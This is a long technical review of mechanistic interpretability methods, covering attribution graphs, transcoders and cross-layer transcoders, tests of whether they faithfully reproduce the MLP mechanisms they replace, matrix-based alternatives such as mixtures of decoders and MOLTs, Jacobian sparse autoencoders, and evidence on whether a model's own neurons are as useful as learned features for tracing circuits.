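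The graph's largest gap is that it doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, but not that a head attended to that earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, which the 2021 work on induction heads explained. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model picked out the right option.

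There is a natural way to extend the method. If we write both stream vectors in a head's attention score as sums of features, the score becomes

$$x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{p,\,q} a_p\, a_q\; d_p^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_q ,$$

with one term for each pair of a feature at the position that looks and a feature at the position it looks at. A hundred features at each position already give 10,000 pairs for a single head, and the interesting behaviour may be spread over several heads. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues developed this approach in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and used the pairs to explain attention patterns within attribution graphs.

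### Open models and tools

A CLT takes a lot of compute to train because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours. They found CLTs at least as compute-efficient as separate transcoders for each layer, since CLTs need fewer features to reach the same quality. Separate transcoders take less compute per feature, though, and still give useful graphs.

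Most researchers can use published transcoders instead of training their own. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which provides SAEs and transcoders (including skip and cross-layer versions) for the Gemma 3 models. The open-source library circuit-tracer computes attribution graphs for several open models, and Neuronpedia lets people generate and explore them in a browser.

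## Does a sparse replacement work in the same way as the MLP it replaces?

A transcoder's training loss rewards accurate outputs and few active features, but it doesn't compare the transcoder's internal steps with the MLP's. A transcoder could therefore match the MLP's outputs by different steps, just as two programs can sort the same list by different steps, and the outputs alone wouldn't show the difference. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a substitute reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original.

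Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated this problem when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, and the description is valid if its features are interpretable and reconstruct the activations well, even if it is awkward to use. Researchers use a transcoder to explain how the layer computes its output, and that explanation can be wrong even when the features are interpretable and the error on ordinary text is low. A transcoder that matches the layer on ordinary text may differ from it on unusual inputs, so a researcher who trusts the wrong explanation may mispredict how the model will behave on those inputs.

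A transcoder can differ only so much from the MLP in how it works, because it starts from the layer's real input and must predict the layer's real output after a single nonlinearity. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. But the transcoder could still work somewhat differently within that one step.

### Memorising a point that the model never memorised

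Olah's toy model is a layer that takes the absolute value of each input number:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Two neurons per number compute this exactly. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and a transcoder trained on this data finds the same two features per number. Olah then replaced 5% of the training inputs with a single fixed point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The original layer has no special mechanism for $p$, but the new transcoder learned one, which adds

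$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This "datapoint feature" activates on $p$ and outputs $p$. The features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer activate on $p$.

The sparsity penalty explains why. The faithful solution needs three active features to handle $p$, and the datapoint feature does it alone.

A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the feature for $x_1$ has changed from $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ to $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, with matching changes for $x_2$ and $x_3$. For inputs that aren't negative, the first three outputs are:

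| Input | Original layer | Transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 4) |

If most training inputs resemble the first two, the transcoder's average error will be low even though it is badly wrong on the other two.

Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed. Language models probably memorise some of their training data, and a transcoder should have features for the memorised data. But a datapoint feature looks the same whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

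### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For a ReLU layer it is a sum over the neurons that are on:

$$J(x) = \sum_{i \text{ on}} v_i\, w_i^{\top}.$$

Reordering the neurons doesn't change this matrix, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. That makes the Jacobian, taken over many inputs, a better basis for comparing two layers' mechanisms than their raw weights. At the point $p$, the original layer and the simplified transcoder give the same output, but for the first three numbers their Jacobians are

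$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each output depends on all three. Olah therefore added a penalty to the training loss,

$$\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \|_F^2 ,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, or 6 in this example. For a layer of GPT-2 small's width, each Jacobian has 589,824 entries per token, so computing the penalty directly would be very expensive. It is equal to an average over random vectors $v$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

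$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \| J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{TC}}\, v \|^2 .$$

Each term takes little computation and doesn't require building either matrix. In the example, if the entries of $v$ are random signs, all three agree a quarter of the time and the squared length is 12. Otherwise it is 4, so the average is 6.

With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared from Olah's transcoder, although the features for the three numbers in $p$ remained slightly distorted. A transcoder can also exploit the penalty by using a feature with large weights and a very negative bias. Such a feature can correct the Jacobian while barely active, so it adds little to a sparsity penalty that grows with activation. A sparsity penalty closer to a plain count of active features makes this harder.

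Matching the MLP's Jacobian exactly wouldn't be desirable in a real model, because of superposition. Suppose the one active feature is spread over 10 neurons that also help represent other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value, from the active feature, and nine small ones, from whatever else those neurons represent. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions.) A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce the interference it was supposed to remove. Nobody knows in advance where the useful part of the Jacobian ends, so it is hard to say how closely a transcoder should match it.

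Olah presents all this as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting, and the toy model can't show how often real transcoders memorise. (The next section covers tests of the Jacobians of real transcoders.) *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a transcoder in a transformer whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. The transcoder's decoder vectors were closer to the true ones than an SAE's, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. This is a relative gain, though, and the test favours transcoders because the layer already has a transcoder's form.

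### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to diverge, because a feature that reads the stream at one layer can write to the MLP outputs of all later ones. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a circuit they built by hand. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

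where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, one of the other two does. The second MLP layer has a single neuron that adds the four outputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only when both XORs are true.

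A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer, reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. It used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps, with second-layer features that read only the intermediate results.

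The proposed explanation is that writing to extra layers adds very little to a CLT's penalty. The penalty usually depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the joined vector has length 4, whereas 16 separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of 16. A CLT can therefore reduce the penalty by computing a result early and writing it to many layers.

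This doesn't fully explain the toy result, though. Each XOR is true for half of the inputs and both are true for a quarter, so the original circuit has 1.25 active neurons on average. The CLT had about 2 active features, so it would have been sparser by that count if it had copied the original neurons. The experiment shows that training can find an unfaithful solution even when a faithful one is available, but it's less clear why.

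### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

The true circuit in a real model is unknown, so Lange and colleagues looked for signs that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) place too much of the computation in early layers. They trained a CLT and a set of single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top output token came from the first two layers. With single-layer transcoders, the contribution accumulated steadily with depth.

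They also compared the two kinds of graph for a passage from the MIT software licence, where Gemma continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the single-layer transcoders' graph, one group of features promoted forms of the word "sell" and another promoted present-tense verbs in general. The CLT's graph had nothing like the second group and looked much more like a memorised link from the licence's words to "sell".

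There is some evidence that the verb features are real. They activated on 11 of 20 other prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made Gemma answer "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that Gemma couldn't have memorised. This shows that the model responds to those directions, but not that it normally uses them as an intermediate step. The two sets of transcoders also came from different teams, so differences in training could explain some of the disagreement. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right about this passage and the single-layer transcoders wrong.

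CLTs sometimes keep the middle step. In the Dallas example, the CLT's graph included the Texas step, and swapping in California confirmed it in the original model. This kind of intervention can also distinguish a skipped step from the repetition across layers that CLTs were designed to simplify. Breaking the link between an earlier layer and a later one should do little damage if the later layer only repeats a feature, but the behaviour should fail if the later layer needs the earlier one's result.

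In the online discussion of an early version, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT's outputs differ from the original's, such as values other than 1 and −1. On this view, an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently. For example, one might multiply by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Both are reasonable uses of "unfaithful", but the reader's has the advantage that one can test it without already knowing the true circuit.

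Another reader had tried one of the suggested remedies, which is to sum the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately so that the penalty grows in proportion to the number of layers the feature writes to. This made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers in CLTs for Qwen 3. It is only one informal report, but it is evidence against the idea that too small a penalty on extra decoder vectors is the main cause.

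### A guarantee about outputs

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a formal approach to inputs that nobody has tested. They say that a transcoder is $\delta$-equivalent to an MLP layer on a set of inputs $\mathcal{H}$ if

$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

which means that no output coordinate differs by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the set. Their main proposition concerns an algorithm that tries to verify this for a box, meaning a set in which each input coordinate ranges over an interval. If the algorithm succeeds, the bound holds at every point in the box.

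The verification method encloses each nonlinearity in a linear function plus an error range. For example, if a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, then $\text{ReLU}(z)$ always lies within 0.25 of $0.5z + 0.25$. Carrying these ranges through the MLP and the transcoder gives an upper limit on their difference. This limit can be larger than the true maximum difference, so failing to verify a given $\delta$ doesn't prove that the true maximum exceeds $\delta$. Ladner and Althoff therefore also search for inputs with a large difference, which gives a lower limit on the maximum.

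Checking a whole box of inputs catches mistakes that checking single points misses. In the absolute-value example, the simplified transcoder is exactly right at $p$. But if each of the first three inputs can vary by 0.1, its outputs can be off by 0.2, while a faithful transcoder's outputs would still be exact.

On GPT-2, both transcoders and SAEs differed substantially from the original MLP at every layer, and the differences grew in later layers. The lower limits on the difference grew too, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. Retraining an SAE with the verification bound as part of its loss reduced the verified limit by about 90% and left only 13.9 features active on average.

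The guarantee covers one layer at a time, and its input sets come from the activations of a sentence and its paraphrases, not from tracking every possible paraphrase through the earlier layers. Chaining the guarantees through the whole model would need larger sets than the team could verify, about five times larger in one GPT-2 layer. The definition also compares only outputs, so two mechanisms that give the same outputs throughout the box would pass, however different their steps are.

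The same paper reports that rewording a sentence can change which features are active. The team searched the region spanned by the activations of a sentence's paraphrases for the point where the 20 most active features changed the most. For Gemma 2 2B's transcoders, about 14 of the 20 remained on average when the paraphrases replaced a single word with a synonym, and about 9 when a language model rewrote the sentence. This isn't evidence of unfaithfulness by itself, because rewording can change the model's behavior too. For example, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements.

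### Replacing features with matrices

A transcoder with 32 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 32, since each feature contributes a single product $d_i e_i^{\top}$. The transcoder can therefore respond to changes in at most 32 independent directions of its input, while an MLP layer in GPT-2 small could respond to changes in up to 768. Because of this limit, two groups have tried using whole matrices as the sparse units.

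Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, propose the Mixture of Decoders:

$$\text{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(x)\, W_n\, \sigma(Ex), \qquad W_n = \text{diag}(c_n)\, D .$$

Here $\sigma(Ex)$ is a layer of ordinary neurons, as many as in the original MLP, and each $W_n$ is an "expert" that turns their activations into an output. A router sets all but $K$ of the coefficients $a_n(x)$ to zero. The experts share one matrix $D$ and differ only in the vector $c_n$, which keeps the number of parameters manageable. For Llama-3.2-3B, a layer with about 86,000 experts has 604 million parameters, the same as the transcoder used for comparison, whereas a separate full matrix for each expert would bring the total to 2.16 trillion. Each expert has the same rank as $D$ if $c_n$ contains no zeros.

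Oldfield and colleagues replaced MLP layers in four models of up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, the Mixture of Decoders increased the model's loss less than transcoders or skip transcoders did. When few units were active, its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than a transcoder's. Its individual experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting topics such as news categories, but slightly worse on average at tasks that label single tokens.

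The equation suggests a reason to be cautious about these gains. Because of the shared matrix, it simplifies to

$$\text{MxD}(x) = \Big(\sum_n a_n(x)\, c_n\Big) * \big(D\,\sigma(Ex)\big),$$

where $*$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The second factor is a complete, dense MLP of the original size. The experts only rescale its output coordinates, so knowing which experts are active leaves most of the layer's computation unexplained. Oldfield and colleagues use "faithful" mainly to mean that the substitute's outputs are accurate, and they treat accuracy as only some evidence of a matching mechanism.

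Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, developed a similar design, abbreviated MOLT, which has no dense MLP inside:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x .$$

Each transform $t$ has a gate that determines whether it is active and a limited-rank matrix $U_t V_t$ that it applies to the residual stream. One motivation for this design was the addition table in Haiku's transcoder. If the model represents numbers geometrically, one transform might cover many entries of that table.

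In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had a better trade-off between error and number of active units than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Comparing Jacobians measures mechanistic faithfulness more directly, and in an 18-layer model the MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially closer to the MLP's than the transcoders' were. The transcoders' match seemed to worsen as they grew, while the MOLTs' was more stable.

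However, counting active units understates the complexity of MOLTs. In the Haiku experiments, transforms ranged from rank 32 to rank 512, and a rank-512 transform has about 512 times as many weights as a transcoder feature, so ten active transforms can be far more complicated than ten active features. The conditions that activate a transform are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features (one transform was active on Spanish text), but its effect is harder to describe because it has no fixed output direction.

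The team solved this by using SAE features before and after the layer and labeling each connection in an attribution graph with the transforms that carry it. Some of these labels made sense, but others were unhelpful. For example, a "France" transform carried the connection from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, and in other cases the transform responded to a common word such as "is".

### Sparse connections through the original MLP

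Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the original MLP and change the features on either side of it. They train one SAE on the layer's input $x$ and another on its output $y$. If $s_x$ is the vector of active input features, the output features are

$$s_y = f_s(s_x) = e_y\big(\text{MLP}(d_x(s_x))\big),$$

where $d_x$ is the decoder of the first SAE and $e_y$ is the encoder of the second. With ordinary SAEs, each output feature may depend on nearly all of the active input features. Farnik and colleagues add a penalty on those connections:

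$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \|y - \hat y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right| .$$

With 32,000 features on each side, this Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But each SAE allows only $k$ features to be active, so with $k = 32$ only 1,024 entries can matter. In a small test, training a pair of SAEs this way took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE.

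In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the method produced far fewer large connections than ordinary SAEs, with only slightly worse reconstruction. Automated interpretability scores were about the same. The gain in sparsity was much larger in trained models than in models with random weights, which is evidence that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned.

A derivative describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a larger change by subtracting 1 from the activations of input features, which had a median of 2.5. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change in the output feature almost exactly. Many of these may be pairs where the predicted and actual changes were both close to zero, since the training penalises large Jacobian entries.

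The test also varies only one feature at a time. The AND neuron from the first section would pass, because its output is linear in $x_1$ whether $x_2$ is 0 or 1. Yet the effect of $x_1$ depends entirely on $x_2$. Jacobian SAEs therefore show which input features matter on a given token, but they don't provide the fixed connections between features that made transcoders attractive. So far they also cover only one layer at a time and only MLPs without gating. Parameter decomposition, which a later section covers, starts from the layer's own weights.

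## Are the original neurons a good enough basis for tracing circuits?

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders because single neurons seemed too polysemantic to use. But these learned substitutes introduce reconstruction error, which a circuit made of the model's own neurons avoids. Recent work suggests that neurons are about as good as learned features for tracing circuits in later layers, at least on simple tasks. However, neurons are much worse at representing specific phrases, and their meaning is less consistent when they are moderately active.

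### Neurons on the benchmarks for SAEs

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) scored ordinary neurons on SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. The paper treated each neuron's activation as a feature activation and its output weights as the feature's direction. A second version kept only the ten largest activations at each token. The table gives the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with neurons from an untrained model as a baseline.

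| Test | SAE | Transcoder | Neurons | Top 10 neurons | Untrained neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Detecting a concept with a few units | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Separating correlated concepts | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

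Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage over neurons. I'm less sure, because the last column shows that untrained neurons come close to trained ones on descriptions and concept detection, so these two tests don't separate good units from bad ones very well. Keeping only ten neurons made them easier to describe but worse than untrained neurons at detecting concepts.

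One member of the team also judged 50 units of each kind by their top ten examples, without knowing which kind each unit was. The judge found a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. But 16 of those transcoder features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word. A broader concept explained the pattern in 8 neurons, 9 SAE features and 11 transcoder features, and with one judge and samples this small, it is hard to tell whether the three kinds differ in this respect.

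The two methods can find different things despite their similar scores. For 66% of the transcoder's features, no neuron's output weights had a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more with the feature's decoder vector. Only 3% had a match above 0.9. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transcoder had split the neurons into simpler parts or invented features that the model doesn't use.

### Scoring a circuit

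Arora and colleagues compared the circuits one can build from neurons with those one can build from SAE features. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". Each sentence has a partner whose subject is plural instead of singular, or the reverse. The measure $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.

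To test a circuit $C$, the team set every neuron outside it to its average activation. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two separate units. Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference with only the circuit intact, $m(\bar C)$ the difference when the circuit itself is averaged and the rest is intact, $m(M)$ the difference for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with every neuron averaged. Then

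$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Lower completeness is better, confusingly, because the score measures how well the rest of the model performs without the circuit. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, and replacing every neuron's activation with its average reduces it to 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the rest of the model gives 1.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.3. The circuit is almost enough for the task, but neurons outside it can also do part of the task.

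The attention heads run normally throughout, as the MLP layers did in the indirect-object study. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means the circuit accounts for what the MLP neurons contribute, not for the whole computation.

### Activations and outputs

Earlier studies made neurons look worse partly because they compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which the layer computes by multiplying the neurons' activations by the output weights. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves and got circuits about 100 times smaller for the same faithfulness and completeness.

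They think the reason is that activations have a privileged basis and outputs don't. In Llama 3.1 8B, one active neuron adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream, most of them nonzero. A circuit made of activations can include this effect as one unit, while a circuit made of output coordinates may need thousands. The importance scores fit this explanation. They varied more for activations and had more extreme values, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The top neurons also came from all depths of the model, while the top output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

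### How RelP chooses the neurons

The team couldn't ablate every possible set of neurons, so they needed a quick estimate of each neuron's importance. They first used integrated gradients, which moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original and averages the gradient of $m$ along the way. The score for knowledge neurons works the same way but starts from zero. With this method, circuits built from neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those built from SAE features.

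A method called RelP closed the gap. For a model with SwiGLU layers, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the attention patterns and normalisation factors. Swish can be written as $\text{Swish}(z) = z \cdot s(z)$ with $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so also record the value of $s$ for each neuron.
2. Treat all the recorded values as constants. The only nonlinearity left is the product inside each gated neuron, $a_i = s_i\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)$.
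3. Compute the gradient of $m$ backwards through this simplified model, halving it whenever it passes through one of these products.
4. Multiply the gradient for each neuron by the difference between its activations on the original and partner sentences, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

The halving prevents double counting. If $g_i \cdot x = 2$, $u_i \cdot x = 3$ and $s_i = 0.88$, the neuron's activation is about 5.3. Multiplying each input by its gradient credits 5.3 to each, so the total is twice the activation. Halving both credits brings the total back to 5.3. Without the halving, the credit would double at every MLP layer along a path.

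RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in the team's setup. The team used the simplified model only to choose the neurons, then tested the resulting circuit in the original model. A bad approximation would therefore produce a poor circuit but would not inflate its score.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on par with SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, each counted separately at every token. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The method still worked when the team chose neurons without using the partner sentences, which most real text lacks.

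Subject-verb agreement is an easy case, since the model only has to carry one piece of information, singular or plural, from the subject to the verb. Even here, a list of 200 neurons doesn't by itself explain how the model does the task. When Arora and colleagues also looked for connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

The neurons' automatic descriptions can be unhelpful too. In sentences like the one about the secretaries, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun had a description that mentioned the Portuguese word "podem" for positive activations and "direct references to objects or concepts" for negative ones. The team had to read the neuron's examples to find that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English.

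### Dallas again, with neurons

The team also repeated the Dallas example, in which Anthropic's attribution graph had shown Claude 3.5 Haiku going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP selected 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total logit of the five most likely answers. From these, the team picked out 23 by hand whose descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

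| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | (none given) |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups match the ones from the original graph, but that is weak evidence, since the team knew what to look for and left out 234 neurons. They had also removed 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand.

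The interventions are better evidence. The team multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, when they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

One of the "say a capital" neurons, in layer 23, had a large effect by itself. The team tested it on 50 questions of the same form, scaling its activation by factors from 0 to 2. On most of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is evidence against the view that single neurons are too mixed up to be useful, although this neuron scored highest in its group and most neurons will have much smaller effects.

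### Two features in each gated neuron

If neurons and transcoders both give usable circuits, some of their units may be the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in October 2026. They first split every gated neuron into one half for positive activations and one for negative.

When a gated neuron is strongly active, $g_i \cdot x$ is usually positive and large enough that the nonlinearity has little effect, so the activation is close to the product $(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)$. This product is large and positive when the input points along $g_i + u_i$, and large and negative when it points along $g_i - u_i$. For example, the gated neuron from the first section, with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), has an activation of about 8.6 on the input (3, 3) and about −8.6 on (3, −3). These two input directions are perpendicular, so they can represent unrelated things. Some of the apparent polysemanticity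 of a gated neuron disappears when its positive and negative activations are labeled separately.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with the corresponding vectors of the same half-neuron. The cutoff isn't entirely arbitrary, because these features form a distinct cluster in most of the transcoders they examined.

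They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With the cutoff at 0.7, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of the active features in the second half of the model, and at least 48% for eight of the 13. Neuron features made up only 4% to 31% of the dictionaries in the same layers, but on average they activate over ten times as often as other features. This helps explain why Ye and colleagues found so few matches. They counted every feature equally, however rarely it was active, and required a similarity of 0.9.

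However, a neuron feature is not an exact copy of its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, counting a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 strongest. It may be that the transcoder keeps only the cases where the neuron has its main meaning.

### Are the other features real?

Three further tests concern the features that don't match a neuron. The first compares Jacobians, as in the previous section. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone reached the same 0.3, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05. In the later layers, simply selecting the most active neurons matched or beat the whole transcoder. This is evidence against the other features, but it isn't conclusive, because if superposition fills the MLP's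 Jacobian with interference, as Olah expects, even a correct feature will match only a small part of it.

For the second test, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both. We probably learn little about the model from a feature that depends on those starting weights. The results, again for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, depend heavily on the type of transcoder. TopK transcoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, while JumpReLU transcoders keep those above a learned threshold.

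| Transcoder | Total features | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, narrow | 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| TopK, wide | 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | At most 13,000 |

In the TopK transcoders, making the dictionary about 30 times larger little more than doubled the number of stable features, to 22,000, which is close to the 20,480 half-neurons in the layer. According to the paper's abstract, only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. But in the JumpReLU transcoder, at least 54,000 stable features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these features and leave them to future work. Until someone explains them, the claim in the abstract seems too strong.

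The third test measures how far training moved each feature from its random starting point. In a TopK transcoder, the neuron features' encoder vectors ended up nearly perpendicular to their starting vectors. The other features kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to theirs, whereas two unrelated vectors in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So the encoder vectors of many features are partly left over from the random start. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features still in use had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

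The encoder vectors a transcoder learns depend on where they start. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started them at neuron directions, 92% of the features ended with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Training from neuron directions also reached the same loss faster than training from a random start. Very different sets of encoder vectors can apparently reach the same loss, so a low loss doesn't show that a particular set is the right one.

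### Addition and line breaks

Two case studies compare known features with neurons directly. The first concerns the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. In three published transcoders, most features that write to the same part of the residual stream were neuron features for these 28 neurons. Removing their contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features writing there had a strong effect.

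The second concerns line breaks. To predict where a line of fixed width will end, a model has to track how many characters the line already has. Anthropic researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are each most active at a certain distance from the start of the line. Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B by giving it passages of *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths from 30 to 80 characters. In layer 20, seven of the eight clearest features each followed the activity of a single neuron that peaked at about the same position. Across all layers, though, only 27 of the 142 features that passed a looser filter matched a neuron's weights. Many of the 142 didn't have a sharp peak, so the share of line-position features that match a single neuron is probably between these two results.

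### Where transcoders do better

Transcoder features are clearly better than neurons at detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair. The pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature in 75.6% of cases, but never in the text that most strongly activated the neuron.

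A standard probing score would not have shown this difference. The neurons distinguished the word pairs from similar text with a mean score of 0.988 out of 1, even though none was mainly about the pair it detected. This also weakens the paper's finding that neurons match or beat transcoders on 113 ordinary probing tasks, since a unit can do well on those tasks without representing the concept.

The advantage was smaller in Qwen 3 4B, where a transcoder trained with a nested objective reached 21.7%, a plain transcoder 2.6% and neurons 0.6%. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the experts' neurons reached 20.1%. A model with many more neurons may be able to dedicate some to individual phrases, but comparing different models can't establish that this is the cause.

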